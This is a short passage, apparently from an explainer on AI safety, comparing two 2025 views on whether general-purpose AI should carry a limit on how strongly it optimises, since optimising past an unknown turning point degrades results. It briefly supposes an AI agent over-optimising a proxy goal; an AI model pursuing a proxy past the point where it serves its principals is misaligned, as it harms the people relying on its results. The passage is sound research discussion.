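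Researchers disagree about whether this kind of restraint is worthwhile. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate the turning point in advance for a general-purpose AI, and that such systems therefore need a limit on how strongly they optimise. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) does not expect the safety benefits of a general limit to outweigh its drawbacks, because it would restrict an agent's useful planning along with its harmful options. A limit improves results when it stops an agent from optimising past the turning point, so DeepMind's objection is strongest when builders do not know where that point is and have to set the limit far below it.
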